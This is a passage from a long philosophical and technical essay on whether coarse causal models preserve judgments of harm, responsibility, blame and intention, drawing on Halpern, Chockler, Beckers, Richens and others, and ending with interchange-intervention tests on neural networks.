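The table shows the share of patients each choice harms in the example. It compares all three options with one another, using a cured patient's utility as the default.

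| Choice | Default action: no treatment | Default action: treatment 1 | Default utility: cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 20% |

### What each side objects to

Beckers and his co-authors object that a default action can never cause harm under the first definition. If a doctor follows standard guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the obvious default is the treatment the doctor gave, so the treatment doesn't count as harmful. It does count as harmful if the default is "no treatment", but then the definition also implies that a hospital that turns every patient away harms nobody.

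Richens and colleagues reply that a claim about harm, like a claim about a treatment's effect, makes sense only relative to a baseline, and that the baseline is part of the question. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, similarly argues that the same event can both harm and not harm the same person, depending on the comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* finds this view unsatisfactory because it doesn't say which defaults are legitimate, but the paper gives no general recipe for choosing a default utility either.

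Richens and colleagues give their own counterexamples to the default-utility definition. In one, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer didn't. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue attempt would have saved him, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him. This case has much the same form as the train that arrives whichever track it takes, and Beckers and colleagues set such cases aside.

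In another example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob ends up no worse off than the natural default, so the theft didn't harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts this result and says that the intuition that Alice harmed Bob is really about blame.

There is also the practical objection that checking every witness is intractable in large models. The paper suggests that policymakers who face many variables could abstract the model and evaluate harm in the coarse version. That advice is safe only if verdicts about harm are the same in both models.

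### When the default-action definition carries over

Suppose that a coarse model matches the fine one in every context, that both a and ā have coarse counterparts, and that all fine states with the same summary have the same utility. We can then write U for the utility of a coarse state, and in any context u,

harm of a in the fine model

= max(0, U(τ(M_fine(u, ā))) − U(τ(M_fine(u, a))))

= max(0, U(M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(ā))) − U(M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(a))))

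= harm of ω(a) in the coarse model.

Expected harm depends only on the joint probabilities of the two outcomes, so a counterfactual match is enough to preserve it, but an interventional match isn't. In the coin example, the treatment's expected harm is 0 in model A and 1/2 in model B, although every experiment has the same results in both.

The condition on the default matters too. Suppose a coarse model of the two treatments merges "no treatment" and "treatment 1" into "not treatment 2". The harm of treatment 2 is 10 percent compared with no treatment and 16 percent compared with treatment 1, so no single value is correct in the coarse model. If a random half of the patients who don't get treatment 2 get treatment 1, a projected abstraction gives 13 percent.

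The condition on utility fails whenever a summary merges outcomes that matter differently to the person. Northcott discusses the hero of a 1970s television series, who loses his legs in an accident and gets better, bionic ones. The accident harmed him if we measure his well-being just afterwards, but not if we measure it after the operation. Northcott considers both measures legitimate, but a coarse model that records only the final level can't show the earlier harm.

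### A rock that injures someone

The default-utility definition of harm requires an abstraction to preserve more, because the definition depends on actual causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bystander, Carol, instead of a bottle. Suzy's rock injures Carol a moment before Billy's would have. Carol's utility is 0 if she gets hurt and 1 otherwise, and the default utility is 1.

The verdicts about harm match those about the bottle. In the fine model, which has a separate variable for each hit, Suzy's throw harmed Carol and Billy's didn't. If a coarse model drops or merges the hits, only the two throws together harmed her. The model with merged hits is a constructive abstraction, so the verdict on Suzy can change even under the strictest definition of abstraction.

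The default-action definition avoids this failure only because it never counts Suzy's throw as harmful. Carol would have been injured anyway, so the harm compared with not throwing is 0 in both models. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific version of harm, which ignores an action's effects along chosen causal paths. If we ignore the path by which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, the harm is 1 in the fine model. A coarse model that drops or merges the two hits doesn't contain this path, so the harm is 0 again.

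Abstraction can also remove the difference in harm between the two treatments. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients. Of all patients, 16 percent die from it but would have survived on treatment 1, and another 4 percent would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 counts as harming that 4 percent only because the allergic reaction killed them before the disease could. A coarse model with only the choice of treatment and whether the patient survives can match every counterfactual about those two variables, but it has no intermediate variables to hold fixed. Under the default-utility definition, both treatments then harm 16 percent of patients, so harm no longer gives a reason to prefer treatment 1.

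Dropping options also changes these verdicts. If we remove treatment 2 from the model, treatment 1 harms nobody, because the 16 percent were patients whom only treatment 2 would have saved. But the default-action verdict on treatment 1 stays the same as long as the model keeps the default.

Abstraction preserves some harms. If an action makes the difference between a good outcome and a bad one without any witness, a context-by-context match preserves the harm, provided that utilities and alternatives also match. If there are only two outcomes and a coarse event in a constructive abstraction harms someone, the result about whole clusters implies that something in the corresponding fine clusters also harms that person.

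### Ten deaths under either policy

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Under policy A, which is already in force, persons 1 to 10 will die. Under policy B, persons 11 to 20 will die instead. A coarse model records the policy and the number of deaths. That number is 10 under both policies, so the models match in every context, and the coarse model is again a constructive abstraction.

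In the coarse model, switching to policy B makes no difference and harms nobody. In the fine model, with policy A as the default action, the switch harms ten people and saves ten others. The condition on utility explains the discrepancy, because the number of deaths determines the population's total utility but not whether person 11 is alive.

More generally, if a policy costs person i an amount lᵢ compared with the default (negative for a gain), then

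max(0, sum of all lᵢ) ≤ sum of all max(0, lᵢ).

The left side is the harm calculated from the total, and the right side is the sum of the harms to individuals. They are equal only if nobody gains while somebody else loses. A coarse model can therefore add people together and still preserve harm, but it should group those who gain separately from those who lose. Two death counts would be enough here, one for persons 1 to 10 and one for persons 11 to 20.

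With a default utility, each policy in the example harms ten people, because each victim would have lived under the other. Harm therefore gives no reason to prefer either policy. With a default action, however, a harm-averse government should keep whichever policy it already has.

A default utility also produces a stranger verdict if we treat the number of deaths as the outcome. If we hold fixed that persons 1 to 10 survive, as they do under policy B, and switch to policy A, nobody dies. So choosing B caused there to be ten deaths rather than none. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts a verdict of this kind about a parent who can save only one of two children. The choice strictly harms the parent, even though the other choice would have been just as bad. A coarse model that only counts surviving children would not produce that verdict, which some people may prefer.

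### Adding up harms

Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms isn't always right either. Suppose two policies each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 by the same amount. Most people would judge them very differently if the victims of one were random and the victims of the other were all poor African Americans. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty α if the average harm within a group chosen in advance exceeds the average for everybody by more than β. Applying the penalty with a coarse model requires the model to include the harm within each of these groups.

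They also consider people's attitudes to small risks. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million chance of a fatal accident, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves it. Given a large enough loss from dying, both expected utility and expected harm favour the slower speed, but most people drive at the limit. To model this, they pass probabilities through a weighting function w, which can treat very small ones as zero:

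weighted harm = sum over contexts u of w(P(u)) × harm in u.

This formula creates a new problem for abstraction because it applies w to each context separately. Suppose a treatment kills 1 percent of patients, and w ignores probabilities below one in a thousand but leaves larger ones unchanged. In a coarse model with a single context for these patients, the weighted harm is 0.01. If a finer model divides them equally among 100 genetic variants, each context has a probability of 0.0001 and the weighted harm is 0. The two models disagree even though the harm in corresponding contexts is identical. A better approach is to apply w to the total probability that a person suffers a given amount of harm. Heidari and colleagues, whose work on government policies suggested the weighting, apply it to each person's probability of harm, which doesn't depend on how finely a model divides the contexts.

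### Should choices depend on harm in this sense?

If decisions should depend only on the results of actions, none of these losses matters for decisions. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think that decisions about patients should also take into account the probability that a treatment helps, P(B), and the probability that it harms, P(H), both compared with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues note that Mueller and Pearl don't state an explicit rule but seem to suggest one of the form

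treat if and only if P(B) > (1 + λ) × P(H), with λ ≥ 0.

The difference P(B) − P(H) always equals the treatment's effect on the survival rate, which a trial can measure. If λ is 0, the rule is therefore the standard one of treating when the treatment raises average survival. The number of people the treatment kills and the number it saves matter separately only if λ is above 0.

Dawid and Senn (2023) defend the standard rule in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They call the alternative "dangerously misguided" and warn that using it will do real harm. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's proposal "utterly meaningless".

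Sarvet and Stensrud say in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy that the counterfactual approach recommends. For example, suppose a treatment would save 15 percent of patients and kill 10 percent. With λ = 1, the rule is not to treat, since 15 is less than 20, and five more patients in every hundred die than if everyone were treated.

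Someone could reply that most of us already accept extra deaths to avoid killing. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kidnap a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, harvesting the organs harms the passer-by and refraining harms nobody. But the passer-by is an identifiable person who would lose his life. In the treatment example, if nobody can tell in advance whom the treatment will kill, it raises every patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Any patient who cares only about surviving would choose it, and I find no comparable reason to refuse it.

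 The organ case therefore gives little support to a harm-averse rule for patients who face the same risks.

### Can the standard approach use the same information?

Mueller and Pearl also make an argument that doesn't depend on giving harm extra weight. They describe a treatment whose harm seems detectable only through a counterfactual analysis. Sarvet and Stensrud answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis uses the records of what happened outside the trial. They prove that under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm once both use those records.

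The earlier drug example shows how records can help without counterfactual probabilities. In a trial, the drug looks bad for everyone. But physicians would choose to treat 29 percent of patients, and combining the trial with the records gives separate survival rates for them:

| Patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians would treat them (29%) | 74% | 60% |
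| Physicians would not treat them (71%) | 5% | 32% |

Researchers could check these figures in a trial by recording each physician's intention before assigning the treatment at random. The best policy is to follow the physicians' intentions, which results in about 44 percent of patients surviving. Choosing this policy doesn't require knowing how many individuals the drug would kill.

However, the rejoinder concerns what people can learn from data. In the coin example, neither approach can detect the harm in model B, because the records add no information to the trial. But someone who already has a fine model knows that the treatment kills half the patients, and has to decide whether a coarse model may leave that out.

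Beckers traces the dispute to the extra variables that Pearl adds to make a model deterministic. Pearl assumes these variables always stand for something real, while Dawid thinks they often don't, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. If a real variable such as a gene determines who dies, and doctors can test for it, they can give the treatment to the patients it helps, and both sides will agree. The disagreement about decisions is therefore sharpest when the variable exists but nobody can observe it before deciding whom to treat.

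Mueller and Pearl continued the debate with a reply in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 2025. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) extends decision theory to losses that depend on outcomes that didn't occur, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) provides axioms for preferences that also depend on such outcomes.

Some of these preferences don't require a counterfactual match. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each outcome a person could have had, then its average depends only on the probability of each outcome under each action. A penalty for harm doesn't have this form, because it applies only when the same person would survive without the treatment and die with it.

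### The theorem on factual objectives

Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed substitute for counterfactuals, such as a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, lets a decision-maker avoid harm in all circumstances. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Expected utility is an example, and so is a reward learned from human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

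The theorem assumes that there are three actions, one of them the default, and that the best outcome of each has higher utility than the worst outcome of any other. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes respond to actions that can make maximising that objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

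A version of the coin example shows why. Without treatment, a patient survives if a coin lands heads. With drug 2, survival depends on a second, independent coin. Drug 1 changes nobody's outcome in one possible world and reverses everybody's in another. In both worlds, the survival rate is 50 percent with either drug or no treatment. The harm of drug 2 is 1/4 in both worlds, while the harm of drug 1 is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. A harm-averse doctor who has to give one of the drugs should therefore choose drug 1 in the first world and drug 2 in the second. But any factual objective gives each drug the same expected score in both worlds, so it can't rank the right drug higher in both.

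It is essential that the doctor has to give one of the drugs. The default action never causes harm by definition, so an objective that always rewards the default is never strictly harmful, even if it is useless. Such an objective is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The proof avoids it by restricting which actions the agent can choose, so the theorem should state that restriction.

The theorem shows that people who care about avoiding harm can't rely on an objective that ignores counterfactuals. By contrast, expected utility minus λ times the expected harm never favours a strictly harmful action if λ is above 0, because the less harmful alternative would score higher. The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, not that one is likely. It also doesn't refute Dawid and Senn. The two drugs have the same expected utility, so anyone who thinks that only the results of actions matter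 will see nothing wrong with choosing either.

### How much harm can a lower dose avoid?

Richens and colleagues apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The default is a dose of zero, and utility is the reduction in symptoms. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams. Near the most effective dose, giving up 0.2 percent of the effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2 percent reduces it by 90 percent.

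These percentages are large partly because the harm is small to begin with. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 milligrams is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. This is why λ has to be so large to change the dose noticeably.

The estimate also depends on an assumption that the trials can't test. The model includes random variation in symptoms unrelated to the drug, and the calculation assumes that each patient's variation would be the same at any dose, so it cancels out. If the variation were independent at each dose, the trial results would be the same but the expected harm would be greater.

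### How strong an abstraction each position requires

For Dawid and Senn, a coarse model is good enough for making decisions if it matches the fine model's predictions about interventions, as long as utility depends only on the coarse outcome and the coarse model keeps whatever the decision-maker will know before deciding. In the drug example, a model that drops the physicians' intentions can correctly predict what happens if everybody or nobody gets the drug. But the best policy one can choose using that model is to treat nobody, and then 40 percent of patients survive instead of 44 percent.

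Anyone who gives extra weight to harm, measured against a default action, needs a counterfactual match between each available action and the default, and a summary that doesn't cancel one person's loss against another's gain. If circumstances might change, a match in every context is safer. The two worlds in the coin version of the theorem can share the same equations and differ only in the probabilities of their contexts. If those probabilities change, a uniform transformation still holds as long as one updates the coarse probabilities to match, but an exact transformation may not.

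The default-utility definition of harm requires a model to include all the relevant alternatives and the variables that serve as witnesses, such as whose rock hit Carol or whether the reaction or the disease killed the patient. If the definition needs to hold one of these variables fixed while another changes, the two must be in separate clusters. No standard definition of abstraction guarantees this.

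Someone who cares about harm but has only an interventional match could cautiously replace the unknown harm with an upper bound, as Richens and colleagues suggest. Tian and Pearl derived one such bound. Using it ensures that the true harm is never greater than the decision-maker allowed for. But the bound is 20 percent for both treatments at the start of this section, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that never kills anybody.

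## Do degrees of responsibility and blame survive?

Judgments about responsibility come in degrees. If a politician wins a vote 11–0, each supporter seems less responsible for the victory than if it had been 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turn this intuition into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other variables whose values would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause. Then

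degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

and anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 vote, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern used an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) uses Halpern's modified definition and calculates the degree of responsibility as 1 divided by the smallest total number of variables in a cause and its witness. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes form a cause, so the degree is again 1/6.

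*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) reports that, in psychology experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, the measure predicted better than competing models how people allocate responsibility within a group.

### Counting votes and counting blocs

Suppose that all 99 voters in the election example vote in favour, and the proposition needs 50 votes. A single vote makes a difference only once 49 others have switched, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/50.

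In the coarse model, each bloc's total of 33 votes is one variable. If one other bloc's total fell to 16 or less, the proposition would pass with the first bloc's votes and fail without them. One change is enough, so the bloc's degree of responsibility is 1/2. This is neither the sum of its members' degrees, which is 33/50 or 0.66, nor their average, which is 0.02.

| Grouping of the 99 votes | Degree of each group | Sum of its members' degrees |
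|---|---|---|
| 99 single voters | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 groups of 11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 blocs of 33 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 group of 99 | 1 | 1.98 |

The numbers differ because the measure counts how many variables change. Switching 17 voters changes 17 variables in the fine model but only one in the coarse model, where a bloc's total falls by 17.

Regrouping other people's variables can also change the responsibility of someone whose own variable stays the same. Suppose we keep one voter separate and merge the other 98 votes into a total. Setting that total to 49 makes the remaining vote decisive, so the voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/50 to 1/2. Under the modified definition, the degree falls to 0 instead, because changing the total is enough to defeat the proposition and minimality therefore removes the single vote from the cause. Yet the coarse model is a constructive abstraction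 that describes the same votes under the same rules.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility as designed for comparisons across models. Comparing an 11–0 vote with a 6–5 vote makes sense if each variable is one person's vote in both. But if a voter's degree is 1/50 and a bloc's is 1/2, it doesn't follow that the bloc was 25 times as responsible.

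In the rock-throwing example, what a coarse model loses depends on which formula we use. With separate variables for the hits, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives Billy a degree of 0 and Suzy 1, since holding Billy's miss at its actual value doesn't count as a change. If we drop or merge those variables, both get 1/2. The newer formula counts the witness, so Suzy's degree is 1/2 in all three models and only Billy's changes.

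### Measuring the size of a change

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables different weights, so that someone who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch can be more responsible for its collapse than someone who dumps 100. The degree of responsibility is then the candidate cause's weight divided by the combined weight of the candidate and the variables that have to change.

Weighting blocs by their size doesn't help in the election. The degree is 33/(33 + 33), still 1/2, because the formula counts the whole weight of the second bloc although 17 switched votes would be enough. If we count only the votes that switch, we get

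33/(33 + 17) = 33/50,

which is exactly the sum of the members' degrees. A group of s voters gets s/50 by the same calculation, for any s up to 50 and however we group the others. Larger groups get 1.

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) also includes distances in the measure, for the positions of obstacles. This works when all the changes share a unit, such as votes or metres. It is harder to say how many units of change separate Billy's throwing from his not throwing, or how that compares with a change in the weather.

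### Blame and the firing squad

Responsibility depends on the facts, but blame also depends on what the agent believed. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, using the agent's probabilities before acting:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

A situation consists of a causal model and a context, so the agent can be unsure about both how the world works and what the facts are.

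In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets were certain that he had blanks, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

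If a coarse model merges the ten shots into one variable for whether the squad fires, the squad's degree of blame is 1, the same as the sum of the marksmen's. Theirs sum to 1 because one marksman bears all the responsibility in each context. By contrast, if each of the 99 voters is certain that everyone will vote in favour, each has a degree of blame of 1/50, and the total is 1.98.

An interventional match doesn't preserve blame in this sense. In the coin example, a doctor's degree of blame for a treated patient's death is 0 if the doctor believes model A, because the treatment never affects anyone in that model. It is 1/2 if the doctor believes model B, because the treatment kills half of the patients.

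### Whose model fixes the blame?

Suppose a voter models an election with two variables, one for their own vote and one for everyone else's votes, while a judge uses a variable for each vote. Both are certain that the vote will be unanimous, and they agree about what would happen if any given number of people switched. The voter's degree of blame is 1/2 in the voter's model and 1/50 in the judge's.

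One solution is to take the probabilities from the voter and the variables from the judge. Ignorance can then still excuse people, but they can't change their blame just by describing the situation differently. But the judge may have to supply missing probabilities. A marksman who thinks only about whether the squad will fire may have no opinion about who has the live bullets. To assign him a blame of 1/10, the judge has to assume that he would have considered all ten possibilities equally likely.

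Someone can also deserve blame for using a coarse model. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about this side effect, so the blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But the side effect was well documented, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would have had after doing so.

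Their definition works with either set of beliefs, or with what the doctor believed after the death. They note that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant. An abstraction map can translate between two models, but it can't determine which beliefs a person ought to have had.

### Foresight

Responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense ignores the alternatives that were open to an agent and what they would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include both. They define the blameworthiness of an action a for an outcome, compared with an alternative a′, as

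max(0, P(outcome after a) − P(outcome after a′)) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a)))/N.

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and N determines how much costs matter. The overall degree is the largest value given by any alternative. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying is therefore not very blameworthy for the stranger's death.

The probabilities in this formula concern one action at a time, so an interventional match preserves them. The measure gives 0 in both models of the coin example. The coarse model must also keep the relevant alternatives and their costs, and it must distinguish the outcomes being judged. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. Pulling it can't help five of them but lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 20 percent. If costs are negligible, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness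 of 0.8 for the sixth death. In a coarse model that records only whether anybody died, the agent's blameworthiness is 0, because people die whether or not the agent pulls the lever.

This kind of blame can disappear when many people act. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim, and each is certain that the other's shot would be fatal anyway. Neither raises the probability of death by his own lights, so neither is blameworthy. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. On his account, someone is responsible for an outcome if their action caused it and they believed that an alternative would have

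- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that they would cause it.

The second possibility, like the requirement of causation, makes responsibility depend on judgments about actual causes. Suppose the first assassin's bullet arrives slightly earlier, and the victim collapses and so avoids the second. The second assassin isn't responsible for the death, though Beckers still considers the attempt blameworthy. As with the rocks, dropping the variables for the hits removes the difference between the assassins. Each shot is then a cause under Beckers's definition, and a second assassin who believed the coarse model would be responsible for the death in that model.

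Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. An interventional match preserves the first term but not the second, so α determines how much a coarse model can distort the result.

### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention requires still more of an abstraction. Roughly, an agent intends to affect certain variables by an action if some alternative would have been at least as good had those variables still taken the values they take under the chosen action. The set must also be minimal.

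They apply this to a trolley that is about to kill five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. In a model with separate variables for the hit, the man's death and the trolley's stopping, the agent intends the hit, because there would be no reason to pull the lever if the trolley were going to hit the man anyway. The agent doesn't intend the death, because the agent would still pull the lever if the man were going to die anyway but without stopping the trolley.

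Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the agent does intend the death in a smaller model where the death itself stops the trolley. That model gets some counterfactuals wrong, since the trolley would still stop if the man survived the hit. Merging the hit and the death into one four-valued variable avoids this error and gives a constructive abstraction, but the definition of intention then implies that the agent intended the man to be hit and killed. A coarse model has to keep an agent's means separate from the side effects of the action to preserve judgments about intention.

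Removing an unchosen option can also change what someone intended. In another of their examples, a philanthropist cares equally about schools and clinics and funds a program that supports five schools and four clinics. A rejected program would have supported two schools and five clinics. If we compare his choice with both the rejected program and doing nothing, he intended to support only the schools, because he would have switched programs if the five schools would have been supported either way. If we remove the rejected program, he intended to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeler choose which alternatives to use for comparison, and a coarse model has to keep those alternatives.

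### Dividing blame among a fixed set of people

Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do. Each fisherman's individual blameworthiness is close to 0, but the group's is close to 1 if we treat it as a single agent that could have chosen differently.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start by assigning blame to every group of people, depending on how much the group could have lowered the probability of the outcome and what it would have cost to coordinate. They then divide the blame of the whole group using the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine that people join the group one by one in a random order. Each person's share is the average amount by which their arrival increases the group's blame. This is the only rule that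 satisfies three conditions:

1. The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
2. Renaming people doesn't change their shares.
3. Someone who adds more to the blame of every group in one case than in another gets at least as large a share.

Suppose a group's blame for the unanimous vote is 1 if it has at least 50 members, enough to have changed the result together, and 0 otherwise. Each voter's share is then 1/99, so the 33 members of a bloc have 1/3 between them. Each bloc also gets 1/3 if we treat the three blocs as three people. But if we merge only one bloc and leave the other 66 voters separate, its share rises to 33/67, or about 49 percent. The bloc tips the balance when between 17 and 49 voters have joined before it, which is true of 33 of its 67 equally likely positions.

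No other rule for dividing blame can fix this if it ignores names and shares out the whole total. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, prove that under any such rule, merging or splitting must sometimes change what people get. Their proof uses three people and assumes, for contradiction, that regrouping never changes anyone's share. Persons 1 and 2 have a value of 1 each on their own, and person 3 has 2. Persons 1 and 2 have 4 together, the other pairs have 3, and all three have 6. Dividing by 6 would turn these values into degrees of blame.

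- Merge persons 1 and 2. This leaves one player with 4 and another with 2. Merging two of three identical people, who have 2 each and 4 in pairs, gives the same game, and identical people must get 2 each. Person 3 therefore gets 2, and so do persons 1 and 2, who are interchangeable.
- Merge persons 2 and 3 instead. This leaves one player with 3 and another with 1. Merging three of four identical people, who have 1 each, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 in total, gives the same game. Identical people would get 1.5 each, so person 1 gets 1.5, not 2.

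We could stop requiring the shares to add up to the total and use the Banzhaf value, which averages what a person adds to every possible group of the others, with equal weight on each group. *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus and Takeng, 2024) discusses Ehud Lehrer's theorem that when two players merge, their joint value is exactly the sum of their separate values. In the election, each voter has a value of about 0.08 and a merged pair has about 0.16. But all 99 values add up to about 8. The theorem also doesn't extend to larger mergers, because merging one pair changes other people's values. For example, each of the three blocs has a value of 1/2, while its members' values add up to about 2.65.

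A measure does survive regrouping if we fix the list of people in advance, calculate their Shapley shares in the fine model, and give each group the sum of its members' shares. A bloc's share is then 1/3 however we model the election. But this number doesn't measure what the bloc could have done. Its 33 members couldn't have changed the result by themselves, so their blame as a separate group is 0. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that a group's blame can differ from the sum of its members' shares, since a few fishermen who can't save the lake may still deserve part of the blame for its collapse.

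The calculation also depends on what every group could have done, including groups with members from several blocs, and a coarse model may lack that information. Bloc totals are enough if the members of each bloc are interchangeable, but not if some could have changed their votes much more easily than others.

Fixing the list of people doesn't settle whose beliefs to use either. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, five members of a committee of seven vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Their degrees of blame range from about 0.07 to 0.13 when each is calculated from that member's own beliefs and costs. The blame of the whole committee ranges from about 0.32 to 0.56, depending on which member's beliefs one uses. Shares calculated from different people's beliefs don't have to add up to any of these totals, and Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what the beliefs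 of a group would be.

Some philosophers would reject the division itself. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the ingredients in combination, not from a separate contribution by each. Even if blame is divisible, the method needs a natural set of units to divide it among. For blame, the units are people, but there is no obvious equivalent for dividing responsibility for a forest fire between the rain and the lightning.

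## What happens when these tests are run on neural networks and simulated systems?

Researchers can easily rerun an artificial neural network, but they can't rerun a patient's case without the drug. A network consists of layers of many simple units (neurons), each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that researchers can measure and change these numbers exactly, which they can't do with brains or the weather.

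The neural network is the fine model, and the coarse model is a proposed explanation of how the network arrives at its answers. Researchers know all the network's equations, but there are far too many for anyone to understand. The network's input is the context, since it determines everything else. To find out what would have happened in the same case, researchers change one part of the network and run it again on the same input. They can therefore test whether the two models match context by context.

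### Copying values from another input

*Causal Abstraction* works through a small example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The coarse model determines whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The fine model is a handmade network with eight input neurons, three further layers of eight, and two output neurons. In the first layer after the input, the first four neurons form the cluster for "the first pair matches", and the other four form the cluster for "the second pair matches".

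To test this explanation, one would like to set the first cluster to "no match", but nobody has said which numbers mean that. An interchange intervention gets around this by copying the numbers from another run:

1. Run the network on a source input whose first pair doesn't match, and record the values of the four neurons.
2. Run it on a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square, for which the answer is "false".
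3. During the second run, replace the four neurons' values with the recorded ones and compute the rest as usual.

In the coarse model, neither pair now matches, so the answer changes to "true". The network passes if its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the coarse model give the same answer. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and therefore 81 × 81 = 6,561 tests for each cluster. The handmade network passes them all by construction.

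These tests cover less than constructive abstraction does. Lorenz and Tull prove that a match on all interchange interventions is the same as a constructive abstraction restricted to cluster values that some input produces, though different clusters can take their values from different inputs. The accuracy score is even weaker because it compares only the final answers, so a coarse model can get a perfect score and be wrong about the steps in between.

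### Testing for an actual cause

Halpern's modified definition of a cause requires changing the candidate while holding a witness at its actual value. Copying can do both, taking the candidate's new value from a run on another input and the witness's value from the unmodified run on the base input. Holding a witness fixed is therefore an interchange intervention whose source is the base input.

If a network and a coarse model match on every interchange intervention, they agree on whether an outcome depends on one whole cluster when other whole clusters are held fixed, provided that some input gives the cluster its alternative value. These interventions can show that part of the network makes a difference to the outcome, but they can't show that it makes none, because a value that no input produces might have changed the outcome. Some tests require holding part of a cluster fixed while the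 rest changes, as in the rock-throwing model that merges both hits into one variable. Researchers can do that in the network, but the coarse model has no corresponding intervention.

A high accuracy score is also weaker evidence about causes than it looks. If sources are picked at random from 81 inputs, the source for the witness will be the base input only once in 81 times, so the score mostly reflects other tests. A candidate can also have many possible witnesses (1,024 with ten other clusters), and a single wrong prediction can turn a non-cause into a cause. If the coarse model had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong about each witness, it would almost certainly be wrong about at least one. Real errors probably tend to occur together, which would make the risk smaller.

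### Causes that single removals miss

Much research on neural networks uses the simpler but-for test, in which researchers remove one component and see how much the output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this test leads them to miss causes in predictable ways.

One problem is overdetermination. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either alone can activate a third neuron that promotes the names of countries. If both are active, removing one barely affects the third, so a search that removes neurons one at a time finds neither. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous redundancy in large language models, where effects usually add up and each component makes some measurable difference.

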